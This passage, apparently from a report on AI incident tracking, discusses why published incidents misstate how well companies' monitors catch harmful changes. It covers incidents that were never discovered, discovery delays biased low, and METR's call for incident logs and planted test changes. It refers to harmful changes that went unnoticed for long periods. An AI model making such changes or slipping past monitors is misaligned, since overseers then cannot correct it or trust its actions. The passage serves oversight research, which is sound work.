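In two of the three cases, outsiders noticed the harm before the developer understood it. We can't infer from this how often companies' monitors miss harmful changes, because published reports don't show how many incidents the monitors detected or missed. Cases that a monitor stops early seldom lead to a long report, and leaving them out makes monitors look worse than they are. For example, some of the actions that Anthropic's online check blocks might otherwise have become incidents. Published reports also omit incidents that nobody has found, which makes monitors look better than they are. The Medicare case would probably still be undiscovered if the Hugging Face attack hadn't prompted a search.

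Published delays are biased low for a similar reason. Suppose half of all incidents are discovered after 10 days and the other half after a year. A survey of incidents that began in the past two months would show an average delay of 10 days, because the slower half would not have been discovered yet.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious. A complete log of detected incidents would show how quickly organisations found them and which signals led to them. It would omit incidents that nobody noticed, so organisations would also need planted changes to estimate how many they miss.
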